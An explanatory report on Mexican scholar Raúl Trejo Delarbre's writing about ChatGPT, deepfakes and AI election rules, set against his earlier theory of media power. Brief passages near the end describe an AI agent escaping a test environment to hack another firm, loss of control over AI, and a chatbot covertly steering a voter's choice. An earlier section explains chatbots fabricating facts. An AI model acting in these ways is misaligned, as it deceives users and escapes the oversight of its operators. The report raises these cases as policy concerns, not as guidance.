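# Raúl Trejo Delarbre's columns on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2023

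## Who is Raúl Trejo Delarbre, and what has he written about generative AI?

Raúl Trejo Delarbre is a Mexican media scholar and newspaper columnist. He has written at length about the political power of the mass media, especially television, and his column "Sociedad y Poder" ("Society and Power") has appeared in the Mexico City daily La Crónica de Hoy. In 2023 he published a short book on ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large collections of existing material.

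His post at Mexico's national university, UNAM, is unconfirmed. UNAM's Instituto de Investigaciones Sociales (institute for social research) hosts a copy of his 2019 column *Valentía, provocación, desmemoria*, but the copy lists no academic position for him.

### The book and the missing columns

The only text by Trejo Delarbre on generative AI found so far is *Inteligencia artificial* (2023), subtitled "conversaciones con ChatGPT" ("conversations with ChatGPT"). The Mexican publisher Ediciones Cal y Arena published the first edition, which has 142 pages and includes a bibliography. The subtitle suggests that the book is built on exchanges with the chatbot. The library catalogue record that supplies these details has no summary or chapter list, so it is unclear whether he prints the exchanges whole, quotes from them or mainly comments on them. Because it was published in 2023, the book can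 draw on little more than ChatGPT's first year, and the systems have changed a great deal since.

Searches aimed at La Crónica de Hoy, the UNAM institute's archive and his own blog found no column by him on generative AI. Since he wrote a book about ChatGPT, it is more likely that the searches missed relevant columns than that he never wrote any. The searches did not cover the Mexican magazines Nexos, etcétera and Zócalo, which may have published articles by him on the subject. For now, this report has no text by him on generative AI to summarise or quote, from 2023 or any later year, and his book's title is not enough to infer his opinion.

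### Media power without counterweights

His earlier work is better documented. In 2004 Cal y Arena published his *Poderes salvajes. Mediocracia sin contrapesos* ("Savage Powers: Mediocracy without Counterweights"). *La mediocracia, nueva forma de gobernabilidad*, Javier Esteinou Madrid's review in the journal Argumentos, summarizes the book's argument. According to the review, television and the other large media stand between politicians and citizens, so a politician or an issue that they ignore barely exists in public life. Because a few owners also control the main channels, media companies have a weight in national decisions that no law or election has granted them, which makes them de facto powers. They become "savage" powers when they operate outside the law, or when the law is too weak to contain them, and they abuse citizens' rights. "Mediocracy" is the resulting dominance of media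 companies over the state and other institutions. Trejo Delarbre considered it a threat to what Mexico had gained in its transition to democracy, because it limits the authority that voters confer through elections. He saw the weakness of the counterweights as a bigger problem than media companies' private agendas.

As remedies, the book calls for precise laws on the media's responsibilities, limits on concentration of ownership, a right of reply and protection of privacy. Codes of ethics can supplement the law but not replace it. Competition helps because outlets can check one another, but commercial interest shapes what all private outlets broadcast. So Trejo Delarbre also wanted public broadcasters, with state funding and as much independence from the government as possible. He wanted audiences to organise and monitor what they are shown, too.

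He did not want the state to vet content in advance. He thought citizens had earned the right to be treated as adults and did not need a guardian to decide which films or news they could see. Media companies could keep making money, in his view, as long as their growth did not deprive society of a variety of outlets. He also counted the internet among the counterweights, as a free public space parallel to the conventional media.

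Esteinou's *Mediocracia, gobernabilidad y poderes salvajes en México* (2006), a longer version of the review, explains further why the existing checks failed. Some media laws were so old that the authorities almost never applied them, and owners preferred to make case-by-case deals with politicians. Esteinou quotes a comparison with other professions, in which voters can punish a legislator who acts badly and exams catch a student who does not study, but someone who works in the media need only keep the owner and the advertisers content.

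Esteinou is sympathetic to the book and does not always separate his own views from those in it. His review says that media technologies are neutral in themselves and that their effects depend on the economic and political model behind them. It gives no page reference for this claim, which seems to be Esteinou's own. The claim also fits poorly with a line he quotes from the book, where Trejo Delarbre responds to the Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan, who had described media as extensions of human beings. Trejo Delarbre replied that the media system tends to turn people into extensions of itself. The review also lists among the media's functions that they only portray reality and do not create it, then says a little further on that they construct political facts, without resolving the tension. These statements can both be true if the media's power lies in selection and emphasis. Several other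 items on the list suggest this, such as the habit of presenting every news item as unprecedented and without context.

*Poderes salvajes* shows the questions Trejo Delarbre was used to asking about a communication technology: who controls it, what rules bind its owners, and who can hold them to account. The book came out eighteen years before ChatGPT, so it is not evidence of what he thinks about AI companies.

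The 2019 column takes up a different kind of problem, a disputed claim about the urban guerrilla groups of 1970s Mexico, which some officials and supporters of the governing party had recently praised. Trejo Delarbre grants that the guerrillas were brave, citing the dictionary definition to specify in what sense, but he also calls them murderers. Relying on dated documents that readers can look up, he tests the claim that armed struggle was their only option against the events of 1973: new parties were forming, university staff were founding unions, and more than a thousand strikes broke out that October. He also quotes left-wing publications of that year on the killing of the businessman Eugenio Garza Sada to show that the left of the time had rejected the violence. He condemns the government's illegal repression but does not accept it as an excuse for the killings.

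### How a language model produces an answer

That way of working depends on quotations and references being genuine, and a chatbot can get these wrong. ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of writing. This stage is the "pre-trained" part of GPT, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The developers then adjust the model so that it answers requests instead of just continuing a text.

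To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the question and what it has written so far. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. At its release, ChatGPT could not look anything up on the web.

Suppose someone asks a language model who published *Poderes salvajes*. The correct answer is Cal y Arena. If the training text often mentioned the book with its publisher, the model will give that name a high probability. If the book appeared only rarely, the model will spread the probability over several publishers that often appear near Mexican books on politics, and it may output Siglo XXI. It then calculates the rest of the text partly from that wrong name, and may add a plausible but wrong year. The finished sentence reads as smoothly as a correct one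 because the same procedure produces both.

People usually call such an invented detail a "hallucination," but "fabricated content" is more exact. The term covers false facts, quotations and references that a model presents as real. Unlike disinformation, which people spread to deceive, fabricated content can appear without anyone intending to mislead.

The model could produce the wrong publisher in the example even if nobody had ever made that mistake in print. A popular explanation, that chatbots say false or strange things because they mirror the people who wrote their training text, therefore accounts only for errors and prejudices that were already in circulation. UNAM's *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Tell Lies and Act Weird?*, a Spanish summary of an article on the subject, gives this explanation and describes the chatbot's writing as a reflection of society.

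Later chatbots can search the web before answering, which helps with a question like this one if the search finds the right page and the model reports it correctly.

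## How reliable does he find ChatGPT, and what does he expect it to do to knowledge, education and journalism?

It is still unclear how reliable Trejo Delarbre finds ChatGPT. His 2023 book presumably contains his own trials of the chatbot, but no interview or review has turned up that describes what he asked or which answers were false.

He does discuss generative AI in a later text, the chapter "Cómo no regular la inteligencia artificial" ("How Not to Regulate Artificial Intelligence") in *Reformar para dominar* (2026), a book on Mexican electoral democracy from the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. In it he criticizes President Claudia Sheinbaum's proposal to write rules on AI in election material into the constitution. The Chamber of Deputies rejected the proposal on 11 March 2026.

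In the chapter, he writes about how well software and people can recognise fakes made with AI. He names ChatGPT only once, as an OpenAI product, and does not discuss the errors AI makes when it fabricates content, so his views on what causes them and whether developers will fix them are unknown.

### Six detectors and one fake video

His main example is a video from March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. The supposed Zelensky stammered and the picture was poor, but many people believed the video. Trejo Delarbre writes that Russian propaganda agencies promoted it to discourage Ukrainians.

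Two years later a journalist at The Guardian, with help from the researcher Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo, ran the video through six detection algorithms. Three put the probability that it was fake above 90%, while the other three put the probability that AI had generated it between 0.5% and 18.7%.

Anyone who used only one of these tools could have received a confident answer either way. Using all six would hardly have helped, since a majority vote would have been tied and the average of the six scores must be between about 48% and 56%. Trejo Delarbre concludes that nobody can identify AI-generated content without a margin of error, and that it makes no sense to require broadcasters and platforms to identify it.

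The example supports that conclusion, because half of the tools failed on a video that everyone already knew to be false. It is much weaker evidence of how often detectors fail in general, because the test used only one video. The test as he describes it also included no authentic footage, so it doesn't show how often the tools mistake real recordings for fakes. In an election, such a mistake could lead a television station to reject a genuine recording of a candidate.

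He also makes the stronger claim that the technical difficulty is "insuperable", because generative AI produces ever more refined content and the applications behind the Zelensky video have improved substantially since 2022. But detectors can improve too, and a 2024 test of a 2022 video cannot show whether generators or detectors are now ahead. *Los chatbots, ¿fábricas de noticias falsas?* (2025), an opinion column in the Argentine daily La Nación, gives his pessimism some later support. It reports that experts considered the new fake videos almost impossible to detect after OpenAI presented its video generator, Sora 2, that September. This is expert opinion about a new product, though, not a measured detection rate.

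### Journalists can be fooled too

Trejo Delarbre does not expect professional training to solve the problem. He writes that quite a few journalists are fooled by deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio plausible enough to pass as real. His example is again the Zelensky video. By his account, it confused journalists and fact-checkers for several hours, and some outlets showed it with a warning that it might be false. He gives no source for this part of the story.

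If his account is right, the warning was an honest response to uncertainty, but it still helped the video reach more people. Waiting would have avoided that, but it would have withheld important news if the video had been real. He does not say which he would have preferred.

People believed the video even though it was poorly made, so something other than technical polish must have mattered. This also complicates Trejo Delarbre's emphasis on increasingly refined fakes. One possibility is the lack of "critical context", which he says makes people especially likely to accept a deepfake. Early in an invasion, when a surrender was at least conceivable, many viewers may have had little to check the video against.

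In the chapter, his only claims about journalism concern this problem of verification. He does not predict what will happen to reporters' jobs or how newsrooms will use chatbots themselves.

### What he thinks AI is good for

Trejo Delarbre wants people to understand and use AI, and objects to demonising it. He writes that in politics it could help organise debates between candidates or citizens and analyse electoral preferences district by district. It could also process long documents to identify problems and proposals, and chatbots could collect citizens' opinions.

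He comes closest to a claim about knowledge when he discusses using language models for long documents, but this use depends heavily on their reliability, a question he leaves open. Suppose a voter asks a model to summarise a party's 200-page programme and the model adds a proposal that is not there. The voter wanted to avoid reading the programme, so is unlikely to notice. Collecting opinions by chatbot carries a similar risk if a model condenses thousands of replies into a few findings. In both cases someone would have to compare at least a sample of the output with the original material, a step Trejo Delarbre does not discuss.

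He counts exaggeration among AI's risks and warns against believing that the technology is hopelessly beyond our grasp. Yet he also calls the difficulty of detection insuperable and thinks it is generally impossible to keep fakes from circulating. These positions are compatible if understanding a technology includes knowing which of its problems have no technical solution.

### Literacy as a remedy

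His remedy is digital and AI literacy for all citizens, especially those who "manejan" AI systems and applications. The Spanish verb can mean "use" or "run". Elsewhere in *Reformar para dominar* he applies it to OpenAI and Meta as the companies that run ChatGPT and Facebook, so he may mean developers as well as users.

AI literacy is also his only proposal there that concerns education. He does not say who would teach it or what it would include, nor does he discuss students' use of ChatGPT or what schools and universities should do about it. The proposal fits the active role he gave audiences in *Poderes salvajes*.

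If fact-checkers were unsure for hours about the Zelensky video he cites, a course on spotting visual flaws will not enable ordinary viewers to judge a good deepfake by eye. Literacy training seems more promising if it teaches people to look for the original source and not to share a video until they find it. That would supply some of the context he worries is missing, although he does not spell out such a method.

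Trejo Delarbre thinks people could hope to recognise well-made lies only if they became more reflective and critical. He finds that hard to expect in Mexico's current public life, which he describes as saturated with polarisation and dominated by images at the expense of reasons, and where simplistic claims usually displace arguments.

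## Does he treat the risks of AI as a repeat of social media or as something new?

AI could harm public life in much the same way as social media, by spreading false content on a large scale, dividing people into hostile camps, and letting a few companies decide what circulates. If so, the remedies proposed for social media, such as labels, duties for platforms and media literacy, should mostly suit AI too.

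AI could also bring a different kind of harm. A social network distributes what people write, but a chatbot writes the text itself and can adapt its argument to one person's replies. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can do damage without persuading anyone. UNAM's *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?*, a summary of a 2023 article, mentions an early version of this worry, that language models connected to other internet services might write and run their own code. The most extreme risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it.

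Trejo Delarbre's writing on AI fits the comparison with social media better than the view that the risks are new, although his main precedent is television. The evidence is thin because his position since 2023 has to be inferred from his 2026 chapter on election rules.

### The decline of truth in 2018

Trejo Delarbre had set out his view of social networks well before ChatGPT. In *La muerte de la verdad* ("The Death of Truth"), a column of 23 July, he discussed a new book of the same name by Michiko Kakutani, a former New York Times book critic (Trejo Delarbre, 2018). Kakutani wanted to understand how Donald Trump had won the US presidency and kept his credibility with much of the public. Trejo Delarbre thought the book also helped explain the decline of civic culture in Mexico.

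Trejo Delarbre wrote that some false news comes from a failure to check facts. But people also fabricate lies on purpose, and social networks give them anonymity and instant reach. Fake followers on Twitter and Facebook add to the deception.

He blamed much of the problem on people and ideas outside the networks. Following Kakutani, he traced part of it to postmodernist thinkers who denied that there is any objective truth. Conservative groups then used that idea to demand that schools give religious accounts of creation the same weight as scientific ones. He also criticised his own field, arguing that it is a conceptual deception to say without qualification that reality is an ideological construction. He accepted that people interpret events according to their experience, but held that reality is more than the sum of their interpretations.

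He also criticized audiences. In his view, the established media had lost credibility because many people preferred sources that suited their prejudices, and politicians made this worse by discrediting outlets that published inconvenient news. He wrote, without giving a source, that 68% of US Republicans believed millions of illegal immigrants had voted in 2016. He noted that people accepted such stories even when no professional outlet had published them.

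Trejo Delarbre thought social networks were accelerating a decline that had political and intellectual causes. Politicians had always relied on seeming credible, he wrote, but it used to be common to check their statements against the facts. Now lies gained support because they were repeated on social networks and in the media that echoed them. He did not discuss the algorithms that select what users see, and he proposed no rules for Twitter or Facebook.

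### Similar causes, better tools

Eight years later, in *Reformar para dominar*, he calls AI and the deceptive content people can make with it a major source of disruption in public life. He lists fake accounts that use bots to disturb conversations on social networks, lies disguised as news, and manipulated or invented videos, images and audio. Fake accounts and invented news already appeared in the 2018 column.

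His explanation of why people believe false content has hardly changed. In 2018 he wrote that conspiracy theories multiply without enough "critical context", and in 2026 he used the same phrase for what people lack when they fall for a deepfake.

President Sheinbaum's proposal covered election content altered with AI "or any other technology". Trejo Delarbre replies that every message requires some technology to transmit it, whether smoke signals, the telegraph or a photocopier, and that people can use any of them to lie or for other purposes. He points out that the proposal, read literally, would apply to someone who draws on a candidate's photograph with a pencil.

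He does see AI as different from a photocopier. He describes it as a 21st-century technology and warns against trying to constrain it with 20th-century tools. He also criticises the proposal for mentioning only content that AI modifies, because content people create from scratch with AI is usually the most deceptive. The way people produce false content has changed since 2018, when they had to write most lies themselves, but the harm he describes is still that somebody deceives voters.

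### Why television is his precedent

The proposal would have required anyone who issued election content altered with AI to label it, and broadcasters and digital platforms to identify unlabelled content, warn about it and prevent its circulation. In *Reformar para dominar*, Trejo Delarbre argues that labelling is normally a duty of those who create content, such as designers, media outlets, parties and governments, and of the companies that own generative AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

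He says the proposal made broadcasters and platforms responsible for adding the labels, but the text he quotes assigns that job to the issuer. His objection still holds, because a station can find unlabelled AI content only by judging the material itself.

He worries that a duty to block unlabelled AI content would have let stations again refuse party advertisements, on the pretext that someone had altered them with AI. Mexican parties campaign on radio and television using state airtime rather than buying advertising, and the National Electoral Institute (INE) sends their advertisements to the stations, which have to broadcast them. By his account, this system comes from a 2007 constitutional reform. Before then, broadcasters had vetoed some party messages, including paid ones, and had set different rates.

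Company power matters to Trejo Delarbre here, but he mainly has broadcasters in mind, as in *Poderes salvajes*. He also notes that social media companies remove users' posts under their own rules, sometimes by algorithm and without necessarily considering national law. He does not discuss what power OpenAI or Anthropic might gain from owning systems that millions of people consult.

His argument about responsibility also doesn't explain how Mexico would enforce a labelling duty on foreign AI companies. Mexico can impose duties on broadcasters, he explains, because they hold concessions to use the airwaves. Meta, which runs Facebook, and xAI, which he names as responsible for X, have their headquarters abroad and will not always comply. OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign companies too, so Mexico could have the same trouble with them.

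### What he would regulate

Trejo Delarbre considers the concern behind Sheinbaum's proposal legitimate but its approach authoritarian. The rule covered "all content" related to elections, which he takes to include a teenager's meme, a private comment on WhatsApp, a radio reporter's story and an academic analysis. He writes that supervising all of this would be a form of prior censorship, and objectionable even if nobody could carry it out. In *Poderes salvajes*, he had also opposed advance vetting by the state.

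Broadcasters or platforms would need legal criteria to decide what to carry, and he doubts that any could be clear enough. One campaign might use AI to hide a candidate's wrinkles or widen a smile. Another might use it to illustrate a rival's corruption, and stations could have to reject that advertisement even if the accusation were true. The example suggests that the legal test should be whether a message deceives people, regardless of the software used to make it.

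His own remedies in *Reformar para dominar* are labels that creators add when they make the content, penalties for abuses (especially defamation), and digital and AI literacy for all citizens. For comparison, he cites the European Union's AI law, which he expects to start becoming binding in August 2026. He says it requires labels only on deepfakes. That requirement is much narrower than "all content" and would probably exclude the reporter's story and the academic's analysis.

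He admits that labels work only if creators comply. His main example, the fake video of President Zelensky's surrender, shows that this is a serious limit, because people who want viewers to believe a fake have no reason to label it. Labels are more useful for parties and media outlets that have a reputation to protect. Penalties have a similar weakness, because courts can't punish people they can't identify, and he wrote in 2018 that liars take advantage of anonymity.

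Of these remedies, only the labels and the AI part of the literacy training are specific to AI. Defamation law is far older than social media.

### The pause letter and warnings of extinction

In March 2023, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model. The letter, issued by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cited possible risks to society and humanity, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*.

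About two months later, a second warning came from within the industry. Roose (2023), in *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*, described a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that AI could endanger humanity's existence and should be taken as seriously as nuclear risks. Hundreds of executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

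Trejo Delarbre mentions neither letter in *Reformar para dominar*, and he does not discuss extinction or loss of control. This is little evidence of his opinion of them, because he was writing a few pages about a Mexican election rule three years after the letters and had no particular reason to bring them up.

His warning there against magnifying AI comes in a passage about regulating false images and audio, and he objects to the belief that AI is hopelessly beyond our grasp. The warning is not clearly an answer to talk of extinction, since someone who feared loss of control could agree with him and want governments to regulate AI because they still can.

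Trejo Delarbre's 2023 book is more likely to contain his views on these warnings, since it came out the same year. The bookseller BookBeat has an unsigned blurb that is probably for this book, although the listing names no author. According to the blurb, generative AI causes alarm partly because of "ominous implications" that some of its creators emphasise, but how easy it is to talk to is more unsettling than its technical sophistication, and users can forget that they are dealing with a computer.

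This concern would differ from the ones in his election chapter. A newspaper or a social media feed does not converse with its reader, so unease about the conversation itself would point to something new in AI. But an anonymous blurb is not enough evidence to attribute the idea to him. If he does develop it in the book, he may have left it out in 2026 because the election proposal was about content that circulates in public.

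### How far the comparison goes

What he described in 2018 supports his emphasis on continuity well. Many Americans came to believe that millions of illegal votes had been cast, without needing a convincing AI video. If people mainly accept stories that suit them, a shortage of good fakes never protected them much, and a larger supply may change less than one would expect. Continuity also has a practical advantage for lawmakers, because a penalty for defamation can apply to a lie however someone made it, and they do not have to rewrite the law whenever the software improves.

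The comparison works less well for private conversation. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which party has the better pension plan, and over half an hour it steers her towards one of them. Its developer may have intended this or may not know that it happens. Journalists and rival parties cannot rebut the chatbot's claims because they never see them. A label would not help much, since she already knows she is talking to an AI system, and defamation law does not apply if the chatbot defames nobody. Literacy might make her more cautious. In *Reformar para dominar*, Trejo Delarbre mentions that chatbots could collect citizens' opinions, but he does not consider that they could also influence those opinions.

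Harm that an AI agent causes by acting fits his account even less well. Suppose a company tests how well its agent can find security flaws, and the agent leaves the test environment and breaks into another firm's computers. Neither labeling false videos nor making the public more critical would prevent the break-in.

Such a case would not refute anything in the chapter, which is about elections. Part of his approach even applies here, because he assigns duties to the companies that own AI systems. A law could require those companies to isolate dangerous tests and report failures, much as he once wanted precise legal duties for broadcasters. But he has not proposed this for AI, and a penalty imposed months later does not stop an agent during an attack.
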